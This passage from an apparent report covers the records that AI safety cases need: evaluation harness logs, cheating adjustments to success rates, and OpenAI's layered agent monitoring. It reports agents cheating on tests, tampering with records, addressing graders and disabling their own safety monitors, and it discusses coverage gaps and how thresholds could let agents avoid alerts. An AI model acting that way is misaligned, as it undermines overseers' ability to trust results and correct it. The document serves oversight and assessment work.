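The US Food and Drug Administration also objects to "testing into compliance", in which a laboratory repeats a test until the product passes. The same practice would work in AI testing. If an agent's true success rate is 6 per cent and the runs are independent, a batch of 200 runs will show a rate below 5 per cent about 23 per cent of the time. If a developer runs three batches and reports only the lowest rate, the chance that it falls below 5 per cent rises to 55 per cent. The reported batch could satisfy every ALCOA principle, and only a log of every run the harness started would reveal the selection.

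Forensic examiners handle evidence that some people would benefit from altering. ISO/IEC 27037 gives guidance on identifying, collecting, acquiring and preserving digital evidence. Its chain of custody record gives each item a unique identifier and lists who had access to it, when and where, who took it out of storage, and for what purpose. If an examiner cannot avoid changing the evidence, the record must name the examiner, describe the change and justify it. Examiners also compute a hash, a short code that changes when the file does, to show that a copy matches the original.

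For AI, the corresponding record is a custody log that tracks the transcripts from the harness to the assessor. The rule about unavoidable changes is particularly relevant when data is redacted for privacy. If an engineer removes customers' names before sending the files to the assessor, the log should record who removed them, what was removed and each file's hash before and after. Otherwise the assessor will find that the hashes differ and be unable to tell redaction from tampering.

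### AMLAS and its logs

These rules all predate modern machine learning. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a University of York method for learned components, such as a car's pedestrian detector. Its six stages are scoping, safety requirements, data management, model learning, model verification and deployment. Each stage ends with part of the safety argument, built from the records made along the way. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), which applies the method to an emergency braking system, counts 34 pieces of safety evidence in the full process.

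Four of these are logs. The data generation log records how the team collected, processed and supplemented its data. For example, if many patients' blood pressure readings are missing and the team estimates them from age, it has to justify this in the log. The model development log records the main decisions in training, including the choice of software tools. The verification log records which tests the team ran and why, and how it kept the test data from the developers. The erroneous behaviour log covers the mistakes the team predicts or observes in the component's inputs and outputs, so that engineers can design the rest of the system to tolerate them.

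Two of the requirements carry over to AI agents almost unchanged. Developers who have seen the test data can tune a model to pass particular cases without making it generally safer, so an AI developer should record who had access to the practice networks and whether any of those networks ended up in the training data. Hawkins and colleagues also want teams to record the configuration of any simulator they use to collect data, and they suggest that simulators may need an approval process similar to tool qualification in aviation. The same reasoning applies to a practice network, because it simulates a company's network.

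AMLAS is less help in showing that the test environment sufficiently represents the one where the component will operate, which is the most important question for such a network. Its argument pattern includes this claim, but the guidance doesn't develop it. AMLAS also concentrates on offline supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples before release. It assumes that engineers can state safety requirements for a component with a defined job, but the developer of a general-purpose agent cannot list all the jobs that users will give it.

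### Where the transfer fails

Conventional test tools usually give the same result for the same input, so after a change engineers can rerun old test cases and investigate any difference. A model-based grader may give the same transcript different verdicts on different runs, even when nothing has changed. The developer has to set an acceptable rate of disagreement, run the grader several times on each test case and keep all the verdicts, because a single pass would reveal little about how stable the grader is.

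A programmer can read a conventional script and see why it rejected a password with a stray space. A developer can specify what a model-based grader should do, but nobody wrote the rules by which it actually decides. Good results on 299 transcripts are therefore a weaker guide to its behaviour on an unfamiliar one than they would be for a script. If the grader and the agent come from the same model family, they may also share blind spots, and adding a check by another model from that family would then do little to improve the detection rating.

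Most abilities have no reference standard at the end of the calibration chain. Some verdicts can be checked directly, such as whether a submitted password matches the hidden one. But no national institute keeps a standard company network against which to measure fifty practice networks. When experts provide the reference by marking transcripts, the result depends on how they reach agreement. Hawkins and colleagues cite a study of retinal images in which the same model's errors fell by a relative 30 per cent when its assessors replaced labels decided by a majority vote of three specialists with labels that specialists settled by adjudication. AI developers should therefore record both the experts' verdicts and how the experts reached them.

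Finally, an agent may influence its own evaluation, unlike a steel block measured with a calliper. It may recognise a test, address the grader in its output or interfere with a log. Incident investigators have already found agents altering records. Methods such as ISO 26262's detection rating deal mainly with accidental faults, and a check that catches nearly all accidental faults may catch few deliberate ones. For any record the agent could alter, forensic practice is a better model than tool qualification because it is built on the assumption that someone may want to change the evidence.

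Version control, custody and the duty to revisit old results transfer well to AI safety cases because they do not depend on what the instrument measures, but the rules for showing that an instrument measures the right thing transfer less well.

### The Nimrod objection

A developer could follow all these rules and produce thousands of pages that nobody reads. The best-known warning comes from the Nimrod XV230, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on September 2, 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the inquiry, which produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for it between 2001 and 2005, with QinetiQ as independent adviser.

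According to the executive summary of the *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards marked "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". One of these was the fire risk from a hot air duct close to the fuel system, and the inquiry identified that duct as the source of ignition. The company did not disclose the scale of the unfinished work at the handover meetings. QinetiQ's representatives signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports, and the ministry's team later classed the fire hazard as "Tolerable".

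In this case, anybody who had opened the records and counted the open hazards could have seen that the analysis was unfinished. Better provenance would not have helped people who did not read the documents, and a thick file may have reassured them. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, calls this "paper safety". He also complains that auditors tend to examine the process instead of the substance. Length remains a problem. Hazards Forum's *Risk, regulation and innovation* puts offshore safety cases at 400 to 800 pages and adds that very few of the workers they exist to protect will ever read one.

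Haddon-Cave still wanted to keep safety cases, which he called invaluable when properly used. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who operate and maintain the equipment a major part in writing them. In December 2009 he welcomed the ministry's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations. DE&S, the British defence procurement body, credits the review with the creation of an independent military aviation regulator.

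A safety case can be short even if the records behind it are extensive. Haddon-Cave quotes Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, as saying that a safety case need only indicate the methods used and where to find the details. An AI developer could likewise put the 3 per cent figure, the known gaps and the location of the records on one page, and leave the 200 transcripts in storage. The assessor should then open some of the transcripts and re-mark the runs. Checking only that a configuration record exists would repeat the kind of audit Haddon-Cave criticised.

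Wilkinson, in *Review of Leveson Paper*, argues that Leveson, a critic of safety cases, gives the Nimrod disaster too much weight compared with the benefits other researchers report. Wilkinson agrees with her, however, that rigorous evidence that safety cases work is lacking, because major accidents are rare and many other factors are involved. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, in *Safety Cases: An Impending Crisis?*, similarly observe that proponents have relied on theory and on plausible, common-sense arguments.

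## What must be recorded about an evaluation harness and its test procedure

Version control transfers well from older industries to AI, but in an agent test it must cover far more than the model. A success rate also depends on the prompts, the tools, the test environment, the limits on each run, the grader, and what the testers did with runs that went wrong. If the record omits one of these, a reader may credit or blame the model for a result that another part of the test caused.

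*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log of a run into inputs, execution and outputs. Inputs are everything the agent receives before it acts. Execution is the loop in which the model writes something, calls a tool and gets a result, until some condition stops it. Outputs are the agent's final submission and its grading. How much of the log an analyst needs depends on the question. The execution may be enough to show how far an agent got in an attack, but an analyst who suspects cheating also needs the full instructions, because they determine what the agent was allowed to do.

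### What the agent received

The entry for the model should identify the company that ran it and the snapshot, a version that the developer no longer changes. Different companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. One company may, for example, accept shorter inputs or run the model at lower numerical precision. The entry should also include the sampling settings, which control how the model chooses each piece of text, and the reasoning effort, which controls how much it works through a problem before answering. These details let a reader tell a weak model from a strong one run on weak settings.

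The system prompt contains the model's standing instructions. An instruction to avoid anything illegal, for example, may lead the agent to refuse to attack a practice network. Kirgis and colleagues point out that an agent's instructions come from the test, the scaffold and the model's provider, and that instructions from these sources can conflict. Testers should therefore keep the assembled text the model received as well as the templates.

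The record usually identifies the scaffold by its commit hash, a code that identifies one exact state of a program's source files. Readers can use it to avoid mistaking a difference in the software around two models for a difference between the models themselves. The record also lists the agent's tools and permissions, because too few or too many can make the test unfair. An agent may fail only because it lacks a network scanner, while one with an administrator's password may succeed where a real attacker could not.

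Agents usually work inside a container, an isolated software environment that the harness builds from a template called an image. The record should identify the image, because an image can lack a program the agent needs or contain a leftover solution file. The record should also include the network policy, which lists the outside addresses the agent could reach. Kirgis and colleagues cite cases where agents found the answers to security challenges on blogs. If the record shows that the testers blocked internet access, a reader can rule this out.

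The record should state the version of the task set, because test designers correct and replace tasks. It should also list any tasks the testers left out, with the reason and the date of the decision. Otherwise, testers could run an agent against 50 networks, drop the five it broke into, and report only on the other 45.

Testers also need to record which tasks they used to improve the prompts and settings. The International Network suggests, as a rule of thumb, tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and reporting results only on the other 20 to 30 per cent. It considers mixing the two sets one of the most common and consequential mistakes. With 50 practice networks, that means tuning on 35 to 40 and reporting on 10 to 15. This makes the final test smaller, and the Network acknowledges in its guide that the absolute number of tasks matters more than the percentages.

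Finally, the record should state whether the model's safeguards were on or off. A test with safeguards on measures what a user can get out of the protected product, while a test with them off comes closer to measuring the model's underlying ability. A claim that a model *cannot* break into a company network needs a test with safeguards off, since an attacker may find a way around them. If the testers tried to bypass the safeguards, the International Network recommends documenting the methods and the effects.

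### What the agent did and how the grader scored it

Limits on tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), time and cost stop many runs before the agent has finished. Kirgis and colleagues cite evidence that agents in cybersecurity tests keep improving as their token budget grows, so a failure at the limit is weak evidence of what a patient attacker could achieve. The record must include the limits and a list of the runs that reached them.

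The number of attempts has two parts, the number of runs per task and the number of answers the agent may submit within a run. More runs give the agent more chances to succeed at least once, and unlimited submissions might let it guess the answer. *Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with 40 security challenges, ten runs of each and no limit on submissions. The missing limit probably matters little there, because the agent has no realistic chance of guessing a long hidden password, but it would matter a great deal if the answer were yes or no.

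Records of errors and retries help to show whether a run failed because the test broke or because the agent couldn't do the task. If the harness restarts every run that crashes, some tasks get extra attempts, and the agent may already have made progress before the crash. A list of discarded runs protects against selective reporting, whether deliberate or not.

For the outputs, Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include what the grader received, the rubric (written scoring criteria) it applied and the decision it reached. The log should also record the grader's version and, if the grader is a model, its settings. A reader can then trace a suspicious score to its source.

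Testers can only record deviations from a test plan if they had one. *PREP-Eval* (Carro, Burnell and colleagues) proposes a protocol for registering AI evaluations in advance and reporting them afterwards. Suppose the testers planned an action limit of 100 but raised it to 150 after 80 runs. They may have had a good reason, but a reader should know what it was and whether they had already seen the scores.

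Recording the operator's name lets an assessor know whom to ask about a run, and recording the date lets a developer find the results affected by a fault discovered later. The International Network adds a label for the purpose of each run, so that nobody mistakes a debugging run for part of the final test.

### How Inspect stores these items

Inspect is an open-source evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). It writes a log automatically for every task set that a tester runs. In Inspect's vocabulary, each task is a "sample", each repetition is an "epoch", and the scaffold is part of a "solver". Fifty networks with four epochs produce 200 entries. The following table is based on the field definitions in UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log*:

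| Item | What an Inspect log contains | What the tester may need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Model and sampling | Model name, service address, generation settings | Exact snapshot if the name is a general one, details of how the provider runs it |
| System prompt | Message history of each run | Instructions that the provider adds on its own servers |
| Scaffold | Solver and its arguments, commit hash, package versions | Any code outside that commit |
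| Tools and permissions | Tool calls, policy for approving them | Rights of the accounts the agent used |
| Container and network | Type of environment, optional configuration file | Exact image, network policy |
| Task set | Version, data source, task IDs, selection of tasks | Reasons for exclusions |
| Limits | Token, time, cost and message limits, and the limit that stopped a run | Reasons for the limits |
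| Attempts | Number of epochs, rule for combining their scores | Submissions allowed per run, if not in the solver's arguments |
| Grader | Scorer and its settings, scores, explanations, edits | Evidence of the grader's accuracy |
| Safeguards | No dedicated field | On or off, attempts to bypass them |
| Errors and discarded runs | Errors, retries, invalidated runs | Logs of earlier attempts |
| Deviations from the plan | No dedicated field, though changes to settings during a run appear | The plan and every departure from it |
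| Operator and date | Start and end times | Operator's name |

Some fields record problems that a tester might not think to write down. A "dirty" flag beside the commit hash shows whether the code contained uncommitted changes. If it did, the hash doesn't fully identify the code. Another field lists model fallbacks, where a different model was used during part of a run. When a tester changes a limit while runs are in progress, the log records the old and new settings, who made the change and when.

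Other gaps depend on the options the tester chose. By default, Inspect saves raw model requests and replies only for the first few calls and for errors, according to UK AISI's *Log Files*. The log still includes the ordinary message history, but a tester who wants to prove exactly what the harness sent in every call has to turn on full logging before the run.

Testers can record the missing items in the log's free-form metadata, for instance as an entry "safeguards: off". The format does not require these entries, so teams may label them differently or leave them out. A developer could prevent this with its own template that blocks a run until the tester has filled in those fields.

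When a tester corrects a score with Inspect's score-editing function, the log keeps the original value and records the editor's name and any reason given. But the UK AISI guide also explains how to load a log, change it and write it back, and it warns that whoever wrote a log controls every field in it. The edit history therefore protects well against confusion but much less against dishonesty.

The record should also include the version of Inspect used to read the logs, which can matter as much as the version that wrote them. UK AISI (2026) released version 0.3.285 on October 25, and a later change made Inspect raise an error for truncated logs that it had previously read as empty. An analyst using older software could have mistaken a damaged log for one with no runs.

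### Four success rates from the same 200 runs

Suppose a developer tests a stronger model on the 50 practice networks, again with four runs on each. The grader scores 90 of the 200 runs as successes. A reviewer reads the transcripts and finds that the agent cheated in ten of these, for example by finding a password that the testers had left in the container by mistake. Among the 110 failures are 20 runs in which the practice network crashed. The runs fall into four groups:

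| Number of runs | Grader's verdict | Infrastructure error | Cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Success | No | No |
| 10 | Success | No | Yes |
| 90 | Failure | No | No |
| 20 | Failure | Yes | No |

The success rate depends on the rule for the ten runs with cheating and the 20 with errors:

| Rule | Calculation | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Accept every verdict | 90/200 | 45% |
| Exclude errors, accept cheating as success | 90/180 | 50% |
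| Exclude errors, count cheating as failure | 80/180 | 44.4% |
| Exclude both errors and cheating | 80/170 | 47.1% |

If the developer had promised stronger safeguards for any model that reached 50 per cent, it would have to introduce them under only one of these rules. There are also other options: if errors are counted as failures, the score is 40 per cent (80/200) when cheating is also counted as failure and 42.1 per cent (80/190) when cheating is excluded.

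A reader can derive all of these rates from the ID, the grader's original verdict, any infrastructure error, and the reviewer's finding on cheating for each run. The four counts in the first table would also be enough, and a developer could publish them without revealing anything about the networks or the attacks.

An Inspect log can hold all this information, but some of it takes extra work to record. Standard fields hold the total of 200, the verdicts and any errors that Inspect detected. If the practice network failed without raising an error and the agent spent the rest of the run sending commands to a machine that didn't respond, the log may show an ordinary failure, and only the transcript or a separate log of the network's state will reveal the cause. By default, Inspect also aborts an evaluation at the first run with an error, so a tester who wants to finish all 200 must change that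 setting, and the log records the change.

The log has no separate field for cheating, and the way the reviewer marks it affects what a later reader can reconstruct. If the reviewer adds a label to the ten runs, the log contains both the original verdicts and the finding of cheating. If the reviewer uses the editing function to change the scores to failures, the original verdicts remain in the history. Invalidating the runs is riskier because Inspect retries logs with invalidated runs when the tester next executes their evaluation set. If four of the ten new runs succeeded without cheating, and the 20 errors still counted as failures, the new log would show 84 successes in 200, or 42 per cent. Inspect's retry command saves a new log without overwriting the old one, so a reader can recover the original figures, but only if the developer keeps both files.

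None of the rules is right for every purpose. Excluding both groups leaves 170 fair attempts, but it assumes that the excluded runs would have gone much like the rest. The resulting 47.1 per cent would be too high if the agent cheated mostly on networks it could not otherwise break into, and too low if its successful attacks tended to crash the network. Readers can look for such patterns only if the record shows which networks the 30 excluded runs came from.

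Even without this information, the four counts set limits on the agent's honest success rate. The rate is 40 per cent (80/200) if the agent would have failed in all 30 disputed runs, and 55 per cent (110/200) if it would have succeeded in all of them. In a safety case that relies on the model's inability, the developer should report the 55 per cent figure as well as its preferred one.

Chance adds further uncertainty. If the runs are independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval around 90 successes in 200 is about 38 to 52 per cent, which is wider than the gap between the four rates. The rule still belongs in the test plan, because more runs would narrow the interval without settling the disagreement about cheating and crashes, and because a tester who has seen the results can choose the rule that gives the more convenient answer.

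### What current guidance asks for

The main American guidance, AI 800-2, is still being developed. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), announced the first public draft on January 30, 2026, with comments open until March 31. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation wrote the draft. The guidance is voluntary and applies to language models and agents. Its three parts cover choosing objectives and benchmarks, implementing and running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results.

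The International Network's July 2026 guide builds on that draft and still cites the version NIST released for comment. The guide is the more direct source for a list of records. It recommends keeping the full inputs and outputs, separate logs for the model under test and for any model that judges it, and the model version, provider, commit hash and settings. It also recommends that evaluators document the settings they tried and rejected, because a reader cannot otherwise judge whether the final choice was fair.

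However, the International Network's guide is mainly for automated tests of models, such as question sets, and places agent evaluations outside its scope. Many of its practices apply to agents anyway, but it refers readers to AI 800-2 and other documents for scaffold design and the configuration of isolated environments. A developer who used the guide as a complete checklist for the 200 runs could therefore fail to record the container image, the network policy and the agent's permissions.

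STREAM, a reporting standard from 2025, sets out what developers should disclose about evaluations in their published model reports, starting with tests of chemical and biological capabilities. It covers how the test is relevant to a threat, how it was built and graded, how developers tried to draw out the model's abilities, the results, comparisons with a baseline such as human performance, and the interpretation of the results. Tests of attacks on computer networks fall outside that initial subject, though most of the headings would suit them. Because STREAM is meant for published reports, it is more useful for deciding what to disclose than what to archive.

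### Enough to interpret and enough to repeat

To interpret a result, a reader needs to know what the testers did, for example that they used "50 practice networks, with no access to the internet". Repeating the test also requires the materials, in this case the networks themselves.

| Part of the test | Enough to interpret | Also needed to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Snapshot, provider, settings, safeguards on or off | Access to that snapshot with the same safeguards |
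| Scaffold and tools | Description, version, permissions | The code and equivalent accounts |
| Environment | Main software, network policy | The container image and network rules |
| Tasks | Number, source, difficulty, exclusions | The tasks and their solutions |
| Grader | Rule for success, version, known error rate | The code or full instructions, and any judging model |

Dubois and colleagues give readers a fair idea of their test of 40 security challenges in a short description. They state the number of runs, the scoring rule, the limit of 2.5 million tokens per run, the tools, the container's operating system, and that nobody explicitly told the agents this was an evaluation. The table they print, an illustration in a tutorial, does not identify the model snapshot or the exact container image, so nobody could repeat the test from the table alone.

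They then filtered out incomplete runs and assembled a database of 1,247 transcripts from four models. That total isn't divisible by four, so the models don't all have the same number of transcripts. They don't report how many runs they removed for each model in this step, which a reader would need to know to tell whether the filter affected the comparison.

Inspect makes a run easier to repeat by exporting its configuration, including the task, model, scaffold and settings, to a file that a tester can load back into the program. The tester still cannot repeat the run exactly if the model has been withdrawn or a website it used has changed. Results can also differ between runs with identical settings. The International Network notes that outputs can vary even at a temperature of zero, which is meant to remove randomness, partly because of how providers batch requests. An assessor who repeats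 the 200 runs should therefore compare the success rates and their uncertainty, rather than expect each run to end the same way.

Developers also have good reasons to withhold some of the materials. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends openness by default, except for dangerous content, techniques that would help attackers, and test questions that could end up in a later model's training data. It suggests giving the public, trusted bodies and the model's developer different levels of detail. A developer could, for example, publish the number of practice networks, how it built them and the four counts, and let an assessor examine the networks under controlled conditions.

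Checking saved transcripts takes less work than repeating an evaluation, and it can be done even when repetition is impossible. An assessor can apply a corrected grader to the original 200 runs, or decide again which ones involved cheating, years after the model has gone out of service. This can reveal scoring mistakes but not what the agent would have done with a better scaffold or a higher token limit, because the transcripts contain only what it did under the original conditions.

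## What must be recorded about monitors and logging systems

A safety case that relies on a monitor needs a dated history of the monitor and logs complete enough to show what it should have examined. A single configuration record can describe a whole evaluation, because an evaluation ends after a fixed number of runs, but a monitor may operate for months while engineers change its instructions, add new kinds of traffic and take it down for repairs.

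### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's October 29 post *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) outlines the system that monitors the company's own agents. The system has four layers, numbered 0 to 3. The Spanish-language technology site Diario TI explains in *OpenAI* (2026) that the early layers use little computing power and the later ones use more.

Layer 0 consists of activation probes, small classifiers that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity. OpenAI tunes them to catch as much as possible and accepts the resulting false alarms. OpenAI also sends a random 5 per cent of the activity that the probes don't flag to the next layer, according to NDTV Profit. The company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misconduct, and the random sample gives it a chance to find what they miss.

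Layer 1 is a language model that reads an agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate evaluations. If it flags something, an investigative agent in Layer 2 can read the agent's full history and run code in an isolated environment to reconstruct events. For sensitive work, Layer 3 compares the transcript with network logs and other machine data before deciding whether to alert a person.

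Frontier reinforcement learning runs and internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skip Layer 0. All of that activity goes straight to Layer 1, so it gets closer scrutiny than the rest. The record should state which layer these workloads skip and where they go instead, because listing them only as "exempt" would mislead readers into thinking there is a gap.

In August, Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reported OpenAI's estimate that monitoring added 20 per cent to the inference compute being monitored, which is the computing power the models use to produce their output. The increase varied between workloads. The estimate is older than the October account, so it may not apply to the current system.

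### What to record about a monitor

The record should list everything the monitor receives. In a 2025 experiment on coding tasks, OpenAI gave its monitor the agent's reasoning, intermediate actions and final outputs. More input does not always help, however. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined an incident involving Anthropic's Mythos 5 and found that the monitor flagged about 1 per cent of the actions when it received the model's reasoning and about 50 per cent when it did not. The article adds that this is probably because reasoning that justifies an action can mislead the monitor. Readers therefore cannot interpret a recall figure without knowing what inputs the monitor received.

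The list may also differ between workloads. OpenAI uses a version of its system on some outside customers' traffic, but it has promised certain customers not to retain their data, which can leave the monitor with less context. Recall measured on internal traffic may not apply to those customers' traffic.

Developers should record a monitor's version, instructions and alert threshold together. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in March 2026 OpenAI's monitor used GPT-5.4 Thinking and reviewed sessions after they ended. By October the company was comparing monitors built on three GPT-5.6 models. The Sol monitor caught significantly more than the Terra or Luna monitors, but Diario TI notes that OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol. The result applies to the combination of model and instructions, so a developer who changes either needs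 a new trial. Outside reviews also become outdated when the monitoring changes. METR and the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring over three weeks in July and August, but the version they tested was the one in use until July 21, before the company expanded it.

Thresholds also matter when developers use the number of alerts as evidence about the model. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment among the company's methods. If staff lower the threshold halfway through a training run, the number of alerts will rise even if the model behaves as before.

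The record of coverage needs to list the monitored workloads, the exempt ones, and the date of each change. OpenAI says it monitors every reinforcement learning run, evaluation and tool-using environment for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. For the wider group of models it considers more capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking, it says it monitors "most" workloads, so a safety case would have to name the workloads left out. Dates matter because OpenAI extended one of its monitoring rules to all tool-using work by Astra only after August 7. Anthropic says most of its high-risk internal use takes place where monitors operate, but it has published no percentages.

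A list of workloads shows only what the developer meant to monitor. METR and Redwood Research found that about 10 per cent of the Codex traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. To detect such a gap, an assessor needs to compare the number of transcripts the monitor processed with the number recorded by the system that runs the agents.

If a monitor examines only a sample, the record should state the sampling rate and how the sample is chosen. Anthropic reviews some of its traffic at a rate of 0.2 per cent. If it chooses transcripts at random, an agent would have to commit the same violation in 347 transcripts for the sample to have an even chance of including one. At 5 per cent, 14 would be enough. Sampling at the lower rate can detect frequent violations, but it will usually miss a rare and serious one.

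The record should also include the delay between an agent's actions and the monitor's review of them. For frontier training and internal Codex traffic, OpenAI's Layer 1 runs at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarises its earlier work to free up space. The company is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes. A safety case should report the longest delays as well as the typical one, since an agent can do a lot of harm during a single long delay.

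Recall and the false-alarm rate must each be measured on a dated test set. OpenAI tests its monitors on recorded incidents, simulated attacks and synthetic transcripts. Recorded incidents are realistic but few, and engineers may have tuned the monitor on them. Synthetic transcripts are plentiful but may be easier to classify than real misconduct. The record should therefore give the number of transcripts of each kind, the monitor's results on each kind, and whether anyone used them to improve the monitor.

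The false-alarm rate determines whether people can keep up with the alerts. Suppose a monitor with 90 per cent recall examines 100,000 transcripts, ten of which contain violations. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, it produces nine genuine alerts and about 1,000 false ones. OpenAI admits that false alarms prevent it from alerting staff around the clock for all workloads. Only frontier training can trigger alerts to staff at any hour. Alerts are off for internal Codex traffic. For other traffic, they reach staff only during working hours, so an alert at six on a Friday evening could wait 63 hours, until nine on Monday morning.

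The record should show who received each alert, when they opened it, what evidence they examined, what they decided and what they did next. In August OpenAI expected its teams to pause the affected activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that an alert was false. An assessor needs timestamps to check whether they followed this rule. The record should also give the reasons for each decision. Google DeepMind reports that most of the events flagged in its own monitoring came from the agent's misunderstandings or excessive zeal, not hostile intent. An assessor could not test such a claim if the record showed only that the alerts were "closed".

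The developer may not have some of these records. OpenAI does not routinely pass alerts about outside customers' agents to its own reviewers. The system can pause a conversation and show the user why, and business customers can route alerts to their own security teams. The developer may then have no record of what the customer decided, so a safety case that relies on the customer's response needs evidence from the customer.

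The record must include every period when the monitor was off, with the cause, the person or agent responsible, and the work done during that time. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that OpenAI found several cases of agents disabling monitoring or launching software without it during internal work. A monitor cannot log anything while it is off, but a separate service can record the gap if it checks for a signal from the monitor every minute and logs any that are missing. The service should also count the transcripts processed, because a faulty monitor may keep sending the signal without examining anything.

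The following table lists what The Korea Times, NDTV Profit and Diario TI report about OpenAI's system, next to facts that a safety case would also need and that none of the three reports:

| Subject | Public | Needed, but absent from these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Types of data that each layer receives | Missing or shortened inputs in each workload |
| Version | Models compared in monitor tests | Exact versions, instructions and thresholds, with dates |
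| Coverage | General rules for groups of models | Names of unmonitored workloads, share actually examined |
| Sampling | Random 5% of what Layer 0 does not flag | Selection log, total volume |
| Delay | High-priority alerts typically reach staff within 15 minutes where paging is on | Longest delays, results for each workload |
| Accuracy | Kinds of test material | Recall, false-alarm rates, size and date of test sets |
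| Response | Paging hours | Number of alerts, decisions and reasons |
| Off periods | Existence of several cases | Full list with times, causes and affected work |

Diario TI states that OpenAI's post contains no detection rates. As with evaluation materials, a developer may have good reason to show some of the other facts only to an assessor, since an agent or attacker who knew the instructions and thresholds might avoid alerts more easily. That reason applies less to the number of alerts or the date of a test set.

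### How much the layers catch together

Suppose that Layer 0 flags 90 per cent of violations and that Layer 1 catches 90 per cent of the violations it receives. These two rates are invented, while the 5 per cent sample is OpenAI's. There are two routes by which Layer 1 can catch a violation. Either the probes flag it first, or they miss it and the random sample happens to include it:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.81 + 0.0045 = 0.8145

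The two layers together catch about 81.5 per cent. This figure would replace the product of coverage and recall in the earlier calculation for a single silent monitor. Each number in it needs its own record:

| Number | Meaning | Record that supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9, first factor | Violations that Layer 0 flags | Dated trial of that version of the probes on known violations |
| 0.1 | Violations that Layer 0 misses | The same trial |
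| 0.05 | Unflagged activity sent onward | Selection log with the total and the number chosen |
| 0.9, last factor in each product | Violations that Layer 1 catches among those it receives | Trial of the reviewer with its model, instructions, inputs and threshold |

The random sample adds less than half a percentage point to the total. Doubling the sample to 10 per cent would raise the total only to 81.9 per cent, whereas improving the probes from 90 to 95 per cent would raise it to 85.7 per cent. The sample is more useful for measuring how the probes perform on real traffic.

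Suppose a million transcripts contain 1,000 violations, of which Layer 0 flags 900 and misses 100. The sample will include about five of the missed ones, and Layer 1 will catch four or five of those. If it catches five, the developer can multiply by 20 to allow for the sampling and divide by 0.9 to allow for Layer 1's own misses, which gives an estimate of 111 missed violations. With so few cases, chance alone makes the plausible range about 36 to 259, so the probes' recall on real traffic could be anywhere from about 78 to 96 per cent. An assessor can use the sample to check the probes in this way only if the log records which of the two each alert came from.

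Multiplying the two rates of 90 per cent also assumes that the layers miss violations independently. Suppose engineers test each layer separately on the same 100 violations and each layer misses ten. The number that both layers flag is 80 if they miss entirely different violations and 90 if they miss the same ones. Multiplying the rates gives 81, near the bottom of this range. Engineers should therefore save both layers' results for every test transcript, so that an assessor can count the violations that both layers flagged instead of multiplying the two rates.

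Layer 1 receives all traffic from the workloads that skip Layer 0, and in this example it detects 90 per cent of violations in them. If one tenth of that traffic never reached Layer 1, detection would fall to 81 per cent, assuming violations were as common in the missing traffic as elsewhere. If half of all violations occurred in fully covered workloads that skip Layer 0 and half in the rest, overall detection would be about 85.7 per cent. A developer therefore needs to know how risky activity is distributed across workloads to quote a single figure for the whole company.

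Even then, a violation that Layer 1 catches has not yet reached a person. If the Layer 2 investigator wrongly dismisses 10 per cent of genuine alerts, the total falls from 81.5 to 73.3 per cent. A claim that staff will intervene also needs records of dismissed alerts, preferably with a random sample that people have rechecked.

### What to record about a logging system

All of these counts come from logs. Dubois and colleagues explain that logs may cover an agent's file operations and network requests as well as its transcript. A developer needs to document the logging system because a fault in it can make a broken monitor look reliable or hide the activity of a working one.

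The event format should define each type of event and its fields, such as the time, agent, action and result. If one program writes "blocked" and another writes "denied" for the same result, an analyst who searches for only one word will undercount those events. Dubois and colleagues had a similar problem when they searched free-text transcripts for words such as "sorry" to find refusals, because models refused in too many ways for the search to be adequate. The format also needs a version number so that analysts can read old logs correctly after the format changes.

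Each agent should have its own identity. If 30 agents share one account, the network log shows that the account contacted a server but not which agent did it. A helper agent also needs a reference to the agent that launched it. In March, METR's David Rein found that an error had left calls to such helpers outside Anthropic's monitoring, and the company fixed it in less than 24 hours. An agent's identity should also stay the same when it summarises its work and continues with a shorter transcript, so that an investigator can join the parts and compare the summary with what happened.

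Synchronised clocks let investigators put events from several machines in order. If an agent issues a command at 14:03:40 and a firewall logs a connection at 14:03:10, the command could have caused the connection only if the two clocks disagree, for example because the firewall's is a minute slow. OpenAI reported that in September its monitor flagged a breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Such intervals are only as accurate as the clocks used to measure them, so the logging system should regularly record how far each clock differs from a common reference.

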